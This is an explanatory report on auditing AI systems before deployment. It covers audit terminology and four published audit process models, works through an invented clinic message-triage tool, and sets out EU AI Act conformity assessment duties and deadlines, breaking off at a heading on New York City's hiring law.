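# Auditing AI systems before deployment: stages, standards, experts and plain-language results

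## What a pre-deployment audit is

A pre-deployment audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated criteria before the system is put to use. It provides evidence for deciding whether to release the system, change it first or abandon it. Audits have long been routine in finance, food safety and aviation, but they are new in AI. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) dates the research field to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*. People in the field still disagree about what counts as an audit.

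### The parts of an audit

A hypothetical clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a month. Of these, 200 (2%) need a same-day reply, and a nurse who reads the inbox in order of arrival may reach one of them too late. A software company offers the clinic a tool, built on another developer's general-purpose language model, that marks the messages it classes as urgent so that the nurse reads them first. The tool can do harm even though it doesn't answer or delete messages. An urgent message that it fails to mark waits behind all the marked ones, and a message marked needlessly takes up time the nurse could have spent on a sicker patient.

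The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides the closest thing to a shared vocabulary for auditing this tool. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) concern the policies and processes an organisation uses to run itself, but ISO allows their use for other kinds of audit, and the terms fit an AI system well enough.

Every audit has an object, which is the thing it examines. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, insist that the object be concrete. Their survey excluded papers that studied fairness or safety in the abstract, without working towards a judgement about a real system. For the invented clinic, the object is one particular version of the tool. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, asks auditors to disclose which version they examined, since a reader may be dealing with a later one.

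Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a law, a standard, a contract or the policies of the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has the requirements set before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Bogen likewise wants evaluators to set the range of acceptable results before they test. Otherwise, someone could see the results and then choose a pass mark that the system meets.

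An audit can also use the wrong criterion. Suppose the invented clinic required only that the tool sort nearly all messages correctly. A tool that marked no messages as urgent would sort 9,800 of the 10,000 correctly, or 98%, while missing all 200 urgent ones.

Evidence means records, statements of fact and test results that are relevant to the criteria and that someone else could verify. For the invented tool, evidence might include the company's development records and the marks the tool gives to old messages that nurses have already judged. Evidence is easier to get from some systems than from others. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the design features and underlying processes that make an audit possible.

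The auditor has to be separate from the people who built the system. Birhane and colleagues accept an auditor from the same company, as long as the auditor's unit is operationally distinct from the engineering team. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a similar view and suggests that a product team checking its own work is doing an evaluation or an assurance exercise rather than an audit.

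The conclusion comes last. ISO separates it from the findings, which record how the evidence compared with the criteria. One finding might be that the invented tool misses urgent messages from patients writing in a second language. The auditor reaches the conclusion by weighing all the findings together with the purpose of the audit, and delivers it to the audit client, the person or organisation that asked for the work. Other people then decide what to do. Diakopoulos stresses that audits produce information and do not guarantee accountability. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability outcomes that auditors hope for. A pre-deployment audit therefore needs a reader with the power to hold back the release.

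### Evaluation, assurance, conformity assessment, certification

An evaluation is a single test or set of tests on a system. If the invented software company runs its tool over a batch of old messages and counts the urgent ones the tool missed, it has evaluated the tool. The count becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares it with a requirement set beforehand and draws a conclusion for the client. An audit usually includes several evaluations, as well as work other than testing, such as reading records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes for the companies that build the most capable systems include both.

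Assurance is broader than auditing. It aims to give other people justified confidence in a system, and it covers how the developers built the system as well as how it performs. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against the activities they describe, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. The paper describes AI audits as punitive, focused on outcomes and done mainly after deployment, whereas assurance continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve it.

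Under that usage, "pre-deployment audit" is almost a contradiction, and most of the work described here would be called assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use "audit" more broadly. Birhane and colleagues, Mökander and colleagues, and Diakopoulos, for example, all count checks before release as audits. This common, broader sense is more useful here because criteria, evidence and independence serve the same purpose whenever the check takes place. However, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that people who discuss "AI audits" often misunderstand each other because they assume different things about the technology, scope and timing. Anyone who sees the word in a contract would do well to ask what the auditor examined and when.

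Conformity assessment has a narrower meaning. ISO/IEC define it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, which includes testing, inspection and certification. In product law, it is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product may go on the market. When the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Mökander and colleagues described conformity assessments involving an independent third party as "audits by another name". The law determines which systems need one.

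Certification is the step at which an outside body issues a statement that the system meets the requirements. ISO/IEC use the word only for third parties, and call the same statement a declaration when the provider makes it. An audit can end without a certificate, because the auditor may conclude that the system fails. A certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### Who audits: first, second and third parties

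ISO/IEC classify these activities by the auditor's relation to the object. In a first-party audit, the provider checks its own product. For example, the invented software company might ask its internal audit unit to examine the message tool before sale. The audit is still first-party if the company hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in using the product checks it. The invented clinic would be doing this if it tried the tool on its own old messages before signing the contract.

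A third-party auditor is independent of both the provider and the users. For the invented tool, that means someone outside both the company and the clinic. Kim and colleagues tested a process meant for such auditors on two real systems. One tags business documents in a large private firm, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed the people responsible at each stage, examined data and test results, and scored what they found against a table of good practice.

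Sources define the types of auditor differently. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors as "internal" or "external" by contract, so a firm hired by the auditee is internal even if its staff are independent. They also count the "independent auditors" required by the EU's Digital Services Act as internal. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the same firm could be a third party. Regulators are also classified inconsistently. ISO/IEC list those that protect consumers as second parties, while ISO's auditing guidelines treat regulatory audits as third-party audits. It is safer to ask who controls the auditor, who pays and who can suppress the report than to rely on these labels.

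Internal auditors can see nearly everything in a company, but Mökander and colleagues warn of collusion and of managers who ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but often see much less. Their access, time and methods determine the assurance level, a grade for how much confidence an audit can support.

### What they audit: model, application, organisation

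Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of language models into three layers, according to what is being audited. A model audit examines the capabilities and limits of a trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular job. The closest thing to a routine example is government testing of new models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some frontier systems before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety issues that the developers addressed before release. Model audits are difficult because nobody knows all the uses the model will have, so Mökander and colleagues suggest testing it on many possible uses and combining the results.

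An application audit examines a product in its intended use. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits when companies use AI systems to inform employment decisions. An audit of a hiring tool focuses on how the tool treats job applicants, regardless of the underlying model's scores.

A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures for developing and changing systems, its quality management, and who answers for failures. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what a governance auditor would look for. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites incident analyses which found that updated control software went into service without adequate review and that pilots were not properly trained to counter the resulting errors. Testing one component alone could miss both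 faults. The auditor would ask who had reviewed the update and who had told the pilots about it.

Most existing work focuses on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They contrast this with aerospace, where a fault that arises in the whole system calls for testing all of it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one component as if it could stand for the system around it.

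The invented clinic could easily make that mistake. A model audit might show that the language model handles medical vocabulary well. An application audit would check whether the tool marks the right messages from this clinic's patients and whether the nurse notices the marks on a busy screen. A governance audit would check whether the company retests the tool after each update. A good result on one of these audits is little evidence of a good result on the others. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model as well.

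### Why before release, and what stays out of sight

Kim and colleagues note that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix at an early stage, which is the main reason to audit before deployment. Before release, the invented company can still rework its tool, and the clinic can still refuse to buy it. Six months later, the nurses will have arranged their day around the marks, and the errors will have reached patients. The reason is stronger for rare or high-risk events, because waiting to observe them in use means letting them happen. Diakopoulos considers audits before deployment particularly necessary for such events. Brundage and colleagues also expect that developers who anticipate independent review may invest in safeguards sooner. This is plausible, though they offer it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

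The auditor cannot observe actual use. Tests before release reflect expected use, and real users depart from it. Patients of the invented clinic might learn that certain words bring a faster reply and start putting them in every message. Even without such adaptation, a flu epidemic or a new housing estate nearby would be enough to cause drift, a gradual shift in the content of messages away from the examples the auditor used to test the tool.

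The system can also change after the audit. Ema and colleagues say that AI services are typically retrained regularly after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its validity conditions, the circumstances that must hold for the conclusion to stand, such as an unchanged model version. Some changes come from suppliers. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. No test of the model's answers would have predicted this, but a governance auditor could have asked what Belo would do if it lost access.

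Mökander and colleagues conclude that auditing language models must include some continuous checking after release. They do not treat this as a reason to skip the audit before release. That audit is still needed because monitoring can catch a fault in the invented tool only after the tool has begun sorting real patients' messages.

### Two meanings of "specification"

The word "specification" is used at both the start and the end of an audit. Before testing, it means the written requirements for the system. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, which can be general or detailed. For the invented tool, the requirements would include the kinds of message it must handle and the share of urgent messages it must mark. The main readers are engineers and auditors, who need wording precise enough to test.

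A specification can also be written after the audit, for the people who will rely on the system. This human-readable specification explains to someone without technical training what the system is for, how well it works and where it fails. The nurses at the invented clinic need one, and so do the patients, who may want to know whether to telephone instead of writing. It has to draw on the auditor's findings, because the company's requirements, even in simpler words, would only tell patients how well the tool was meant to work.

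## The stages of an audit

A process model divides an audit into stages and specifies each stage's inputs and outputs. AI auditing has no single agreed process model. Four well-documented ones come from groups with different needs: a team working mainly at Google, a group from Volkswagen and several German research institutes, researchers who catalogued auditors' tools, and a university team that wanted a procedure outsiders could follow.

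### An audit during development

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a model for audits by an organisation's own team, which works alongside the developers and finishes before launch. The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, each assigned to the auditors, the product team or both. Raji and colleagues call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider this necessary in an industry that releases products quickly.

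In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document or project proposal, along with a statement of the principles the product should respect. The auditors work out the system's intended uses, look at similar products elsewhere, and write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment of who might be harmed and how badly. They barely examine the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent domain experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

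In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what by listing the people involved, mapping the system and its development, reading the existing records and interviewing the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which they list the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure, then rank the failures to decide what to test first.

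During artifact collection, the auditors go through a checklist of the documents that development should have produced. Two important ones are the datasheet, which explains where a dataset came from and how people collected it, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. Ideally the product team has already written both. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write them retrospectively, or write the documents themselves.

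During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they ranked highest. They record the results and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from scoping, revise the risk analysis and agree a repair plan with the engineers. They gather the documents into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, and summarise it in the audit report.

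Raji and colleagues work through the stages with two invented clients. One wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. Mapping reveals that the detector would exclude some people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are aged 45 or under. The audit could end with a plan to retrain the model on more varied faces and to leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family, so the company might stall or cancel the project. These cases show how the documents fit together, but because both are hypothetical, they can't show whether auditors who follow the stages would find faults in a real product.

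The model also does not cover how an organisation chooses which systems to audit, and it does not set a pass mark. If auditors find that a system works less well for one group of people, the engineers will want to know how small the gap must be for the system to pass. Raji and colleagues raise this question in their discussion of the repair plan and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. But a threshold chosen after the results are known is open to the manipulation that Bogen warned about.

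### Auditing what the records allow

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure used to audit ordinary information systems. The adapted procedure has three phases (planning, fieldwork and reporting) and is intended for both internal and external auditors.

Planning starts from any earlier audit reports and a map of the system's life cycle. The map covers formalisation (where the team defines the system's goals, users and measures of success), data management, model management and deployment. The auditor selects the steps that matter for this system. Benbouzid and colleagues have linked each step to questions from a self-assessment list published by the European Commission, so this selection also determines which questions to use. The auditor then has an audit programme, which states the scope of the audit and guides the fieldwork.

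During fieldwork, the auditor collects evidence. The auditee can disclose documents, which the auditor has to take on trust, or grant access to the system, which lets the auditor check the documents and run experiments. The auditor then tests for compliance by comparing what the team specified with what it built. This comparison will miss anything the team failed to specify, so the auditor can add custom tests, although these make audits harder to compare. Benbouzid and colleagues also relay a suggestion that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge its assumptions one by one.

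The reporting stage covers the results, the recommended repairs and the date or event that should trigger the next audit. That event might be the system's introduction into a new social setting or a build-up of complaints.

Benbouzid and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. The first, from an industrial supplier, was close to market. It recommends settings for a complex safety component in a ranked list, from which an engineer chooses. The auditors found that the screen didn't make clear how uncertain the recommendations were. The system also kept no log of the engineers' choices, so nobody could check whether they were just accepting the first recommendation. The auditors proposed an experiment that shuffles the list to see whether engineers still choose the top item when a better one is further down, which would show that they rely too much on the ranking.

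This was a useful finding about how people would work with the system, but the auditors learned much less about the model. Some of the data and models used in development were no longer accessible. The published record of the pilot lists the evaluation metrics, the model's specification and its training as "not known".

The second pilot had the opposite problem, because the project was so early that the auditors had no data or model records to examine. GARMI is a research robot that helps elderly people, and the auditors audited the part that interprets camera images. During a rehabilitation exercise, this part monitors the patient's face and stops the robot if it detects pain. Even without records, the auditors could tell the team what to document and point out that it had to show compliance with European data protection law.

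Benbouzid and colleagues coloured the life-cycle map of each pilot to show which steps they had examined, and called the result "audit coverage". Other auditors could easily copy this. Readers can see at once whether, for example, anyone inspected the training data, but not how thoroughly the auditors inspected each step. Both pilot systems came from members of the consortium that developed the procedure, so the pilots reveal little about how it would work with an unwilling company.

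### Where auditors have tools

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, approached the subject through the tools auditors use, including software, checklists, databases and guides. They sorted these by purpose and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Their 2024 text counts 390 tools. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the number as 435, probably from a later version of the same study. The tools fall into seven stages:

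| Stage | What the auditor starts with | What comes out | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Incident reports, concerns of affected people | A system to audit and a list of possible harms | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | The list of harms, laws, statements of principle | Norms to judge the system by | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Access that the system's operator provides | Data, or answers from the model | 12 |
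| Data collection | Sources outside the operator's control | Records of how the system behaves | 42 |
| Performance analysis | The data and the norms | Measurements and explanations | 116 |
| Audit communication | The results | An account that a wider audience can follow | 2 |
| Advocacy | The published account | Pressure for repairs or penalties | 13 |

The counts are from the 2024 text and add up to more than 390, so some tools must belong to more than one stage. Nearly three-quarters of the entries are in two stages, standards and performance analysis. Auditors have many tools for measuring a system but very few for explaining the measurements.

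Even the well-supported stages have gaps. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper based on 35 interviews and more than 400 tools, notes that evaluation often relies on methods that work in one language and ignore context. That would be a problem for the invented clinic, where some patients write in a second language. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools made for cleaning and organising audit data. One government auditor they interviewed said understanding the tables and deciding what to measure took 90% of the work. Anyone planning an audit should allow time for this preparation.

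The seven stages classify tools and needs. The interviewers did not ask practitioners about the stages, and the researchers sorted the answers into them afterwards. The list is also incomplete as an audit procedure. Kun points out that it has no explicit stage for discussing the findings with the organisation responsible or for changing the system.

Ojewale and colleagues also had deployed systems in mind, whereas a system that hasn't been released has no users to report incidents or donate their data. An auditor can look up incidents involving similar systems and simulate users, but one of the practitioners warned that invented inputs may combine features that never occur together in real people.

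### Grading process and outcome separately

The third-party framework of Kim and colleagues contains the most detailed instructions of the four. It has four steps, with written materials for each.

The auditor starts by identifying the individuals who fill six roles. Leaders set the organisation's goals and policies. Designers turn a business or policy need into a technical problem. Developers prepare the data and train the model, and deployers pilot the system and fit it into existing work. End-users act on its output. Impacted communities are the people the system affects and those who speak for them. One person may hold several roles. The auditor decides whom to ask about what by using a grid with the roles down the side and the stages of the project along the top. Each cell records how much responsibility that role had at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the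 answers differ between projects.

Auditors next interview these people and collect artifacts, meaning the data, source code, models and documents. The questions cover the project from the original case for building the system to monitoring after release. Leaders have to say which non-AI alternatives they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Deployers explain how they would know when to return to an earlier version. End-users describe how they use the output to make a decision and say whether they helped design or test the system.

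In the third step, the auditor grades the answers and artifacts with a maturity matrix, a table that describes poor, better and best practice for each part of the work. The matrix has about forty subcategories, such as data collection, monitoring and guidance for end-users. The auditor gives each subcategory a process grade based on the interviews and an outcome grade based on the artifacts. Both grades use a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

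One subcategory, organisational feasibility, concerns how the system fits into existing work. The process grade is "lagging" if the team never considered how people do the task today. It is "industry-leading" if the team has considered this and has agreement on how the system will fit in or what will have to change. The outcome grade is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

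The two grades can differ. The invented software company might consult the nurses at length and still produce a tool that slows them down. It might also produce a good tool by luck and have no record to help it repeat the success in the next version. A single combined grade would hide both situations. Kim and colleagues claim only that process and outcome each provide partial information, and do not claim to have shown that a good process causes a good outcome.

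The matrix still leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. Two levels often differ by a phrase such as "some room for improvement", and several of the experts who reviewed the framework expected different auditors to give different grades. Kim and colleagues also give every subcategory equal weight. For a tool used on patients, poor preparation for an emergency is surely worse than untidy records, so an auditor would need to explain this in the report.

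The last step is the report, which combines the grades into one of four overall opinions and recommends improvements. For each subcategory graded lagging or basic, the recommendation uses the matrix's description of the next level up. At the next audit, the auditor can check whether the organisation followed the advice and, if it didn't, find out why.

### The framework on trial

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a document-tagging tool that a private firm had already decommissioned. They interviewed four people about it, who between them had been leaders, designers, developers and deployers. The second was a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, which was in testing. They interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users. They spoke to nobody from the affected communities in either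 case.

The interviews about the tagging tool revealed reasons for its failure that no accuracy test would have shown. The project began because business leaders were eager to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the employees the tool was supposed to help. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Employees received it poorly during testing, and the firm never deployed it.

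At the housing agency, one end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on the people it was meant to serve but had no way to get it. Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. One person interviewed about the tagging tool had joined to solve modelling problems after the firm had decided to build it. Some people who had stayed found it hard to remember work from long before.

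Kim and colleagues then presented the framework to six experts for about ten minutes and interviewed each for an hour or more. Three had worked in financial services, two in the car industry and one at a non-profit. Most considered it complete and easy for a professional to learn, but one thought it too high-level and another found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Some suggested adding an "integrator" role for companies that build on another firm's model. The invented clinic tool is built this way, so its auditor would have to skip or replace the questions about training the underlying model.

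These trials support the claim that structured interviews can reveal problems in how an organisation chose and ran a project, but they do not test the whole framework. The researchers collected no data, model results or documentation from either system, so they did not test the outcome half of the matrix on the evidence it requires. The tagging case also helped shape the framework, because the researchers drafted the matrix after those interviews and then revised the interview questions. And everyone involved knew that the tagging tool had failed, which makes the causes easier to identify.

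The trials also did not show that the framework improves systems. The experts judged the procedure from a short presentation without having used it, and the researchers had recruited them through their own contacts and referrals. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test would apply the framework throughout a system's development, carry out the recommendations and compare the results with those of teams that work in the usual way.

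### What the models share and what they take for granted

In all four models, the auditor identifies what could go wrong before measuring anything, and measurement is only one part of the audit. The auditor judges the system against some statement of what it should do, and the results are meant to lead to changes. The models differ in other ways that matter when choosing between them.

One difference among the four is where the criteria come from. Raji and colleagues use the organisation's own declared principles. Benbouzid and colleagues draw on the Commission's questions and the team's specifications, and Kim and colleagues build the criteria into their matrix. Only Ojewale and colleagues make choosing standards a separate stage. None of the four requires a numerical pass mark before testing begins. In their first pilot, Benbouzid and colleagues had to recommend that the supplier write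 down its thresholds for acceptable performance.

The procedures also differ in how much testing the auditors do. Both Raji and colleagues and Benbouzid and colleagues have auditors run their own tests, while Kim and colleagues have them examine the developer's code, data and experimental results, with no separate step for new tests. This takes less work, but the auditor may miss the same problems the developer missed. Kim and colleagues do, however, give end-users and affected people a fixed place in the procedure. For Raji and colleagues, outsiders contribute mainly through the ethical review, and the two pilots by Benbouzid and colleagues relied on project staff, researchers and ethicists.

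These audit models are most likely to fail when auditors lack access to the evidence they need. Raji and colleagues can assume that staff will answer questions and hand over files, because their auditors are employees. Kim and colleagues ask for an outside auditor to have nearly as much access, but their own trials went ahead without the artifacts. In the pilots by Benbouzid and colleagues, the auditees cooperated, but the evidence was still missing because it was no longer accessible or didn't exist yet.

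Only Ojewale and colleagues plan for an operator that refuses to help, by including a stage in which auditors collect data without it. Most of the methods they list, such as copying public pages or asking users to donate data, work only once a system is in use. Before release, an outside auditor therefore depends almost entirely on what the company agrees to provide.

### A working sequence

The four models can be merged into six stages. Each stage ends with a yes-or-no question for the people who commissioned the audit. If the answer is no, they stop or return to an earlier stage.

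| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Question before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The proposal; interviews with future users | A statement of the intended use and of how people do the task now | Would a working version be better than current practice? |
| 2. Harms | The statement of use; incidents with similar systems; views of affected people | A ranked list of possible failures | Can safeguards make the worst failures acceptable? |
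| 3. Criteria | The ranked list; relevant laws and standards | Acceptance criteria, the measurable conditions for passing | Is it clear, before testing, which results would block release? |
| 4. Evidence | Requests for documents, interviews and access | A list of what the auditor has and what is missing | Is there enough to judge every criterion? |
| 5. Tests | A fixed version of the system; the criteria; test data | A result for each criterion | Does this version meet them all? |
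| 6. Report and repair | The results and the gaps in the evidence | Findings, a repair plan and conditions for a new audit | Are the remaining problems small enough to allow release? |

The auditor should set the criteria before gathering evidence, but the order of the stages is otherwise flexible. Interviews in the fourth stage may well reveal a harm that nobody listed in the second, and the auditor should then go back and add it. Raji and colleagues likewise revise their failure analysis after testing.

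For the hypothetical clinic tool, the auditor would begin by asking the nurses how they find urgent messages now and what causes the late replies. If most of the delays affected messages that arrived when no nurse was on duty, reordering the inbox would help little, and the clinic could stop before paying for anything. If the delays came from a long queue, the audit would continue with a written statement of use, saying that the tool marks messages that need a same-day reply and that a nurse still reads every message.

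The auditor would bring together a nurse, a patient representative and someone from the company to list the harms. A missed urgent message would probably top the list. The nurse might point out a less obvious danger, that staff who trust the marks could leave unmarked messages unread on busy days. The clinic should continue only if it can make sure someone reads those messages too.

As its criteria, the clinic would write down what share of the 200 urgent messages a month the tool must catch and how many false alarms its nurses can handle.

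At the evidence stage, the company could hand over its own development records, but it might have no records of how the other developer trained the underlying model. The auditor could still test the tool on the clinic's old messages, as long as the report states clearly that nobody examined the model's training. If nurses had never judged any old messages, the auditor would have nothing to compare the tool's marks with, and the audit would have to wait until they had.

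Suppose the tool then met the criteria overall but missed too many urgent messages from patients writing in a second language. If the clinic had set a separate criterion for these patients, the tool would fail, and the company would have to repair and retest it. Without one, the report should still include the result, but the clinic would face a harder argument about whether to delay the release. This is a good reason to consider each harm on the list when setting the criteria.

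### When to start

An early audit can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it. For example, a few conversations with the employees who were supposed to use the document-tagging tool might have shown that they didn't want it, and would have cost far less than building and testing it. Kim and colleagues recommend assurance after every stage of development if possible, and at the very beginning if money is short. When an audit starts early, the people who made the decisions are also still there to explain them.

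Benbouzid and colleagues also say, based on their pilots, that auditing a system only once it is finished significantly raises the cost of compliance, because by then faults are harder to trace to their causes and developers may not have documented their choices. This is plausible, but neither group measured costs. The case for starting early rests on a few projects and on experience in other kinds of engineering.

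An early audit also gives auditors less to inspect. In the GARMI pilot, they could examine plans and intentions but had no model or data records. A favourable opinion at that stage is weak evidence about the product that eventually reaches users. A late audit examines the actual product, but by then the money is already spent and a launch date may be set, so managers have strong reasons to resist a finding that the whole idea was wrong.

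An audit is best split into an early part and a late part. The first three stages in the table need no finished system, so they can take place before development starts. The tests have to wait for the version that the company intends to release, and the company must not change that version during testing. In between, the main task is to keep records, so that missing files don't hamper the late audit as they did the calibration pilot. A buyer such as the invented clinic should have the early audit done before signing the contract, while it can still make the auditor's access to records a condition of the purchase.

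Benbouzid and colleagues also consider a more demanding arrangement in which auditors work alongside developers through every phase. They think the expense is justified only for high-risk systems. Another drawback is that an auditor who has advised on a design for a year will later have to judge the results of that advice. A company could reduce this problem by bringing in a new auditor for the final tests.

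How much of the audit must be repeated after a change depends on what changed. If the company in the example changed only the colour of the marks on the nurse's screen, a short check that nurses still noticed them might be enough. If it moved to a new version of the underlying language model, the auditor would have to return to the fifth stage. If it decided that the tool should also reply to patients, the auditor would have to return to the first stage, with a new purpose and a new list of harms.

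## Which audits are required before release

Many AI systems can go into use without an audit. Whether the law requires one depends on what the system does, where people will use it and, for the most capable models, how much computing power the developer used to train it. The auditor needs to know whether the law requires an audit before anyone sets the audit criteria. Even a binding rule may let a company check its own work, and some of the best-publicised commitments of 2026 are voluntary.

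### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the broadest requirement. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" system or putting it into service. The provider is whoever develops or commissions the system and markets it under their own name.

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU rules already require an outside body to assess, such as lifts or certain medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

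A provider whose system is on that list can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess. The provider has to write down its reasons before release. It can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or performance at work. The company that would have to pay for an assessment therefore makes the first judgement about whether the system needs one.

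The invented clinic's tool would be hard to classify. EU medical-device law covers software whose maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or prognosis, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. A tool that judges from patients' words who needs a reply today probably falls under that law, which would make it high-risk. Annex III also lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and lawyers could argue over whether a clinic's inbox counts as emergency care. The invented company might claim an exemption because its tool only prepares the nurse's work. That argument looks weak, since the order in which the nurse reads the messages could harm a patient. The exemption also applies only to the uses in Annex III, so it wouldn't help with a medical device.

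### When the provider may assess itself

Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider does the assessment alone in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, all except biometrics, through a procedure called internal control. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies with the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Last, it verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring loan applications can complete this procedure without showing the system to anyone outside the company.

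A stricter rule applies to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose, or common specifications from the European Commission. If these don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, a notified body must assess the system. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

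A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can see the provider's training and testing data. It can ask for further tests, and it must run its own if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product.

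For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product's own law requires. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed recognised standards. Under the Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if it has also followed recognised standards that cover all the AI requirements.

Under either procedure, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. A buyer can tell the two procedures apart by looking for a notified body's identification number after the mark. If there is no number, the provider did the assessment itself. A provider that substantially modifies the system has to repeat the assessment, unless it planned and documented the changes in the original assessment.

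Internal control is a first-party audit, and the Act doesn't require the people who verify the documentation to be outside the development team. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, authorities can demand to see it, and fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But those penalties come after release. A clinic or employer that wants an outside opinion before release will usually have to ask for it in the contract.

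The Act also requires some users to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers most Annex III systems and applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These users examine who the system could harm in their own setting, which the provider may not know.

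### The European dates

None of these conformity assessments is compulsory yet. They were originally due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

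The delay doesn't suspend other laws. If the invented tool is a medical device that a notified body must assess, it still needs that assessment now, but the assessment won't include the AI Act's requirements until August 2028.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules that have applied since 2 August 2025. These rules don't require a notified body or a certificate. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified ones, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable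 after a proper search.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

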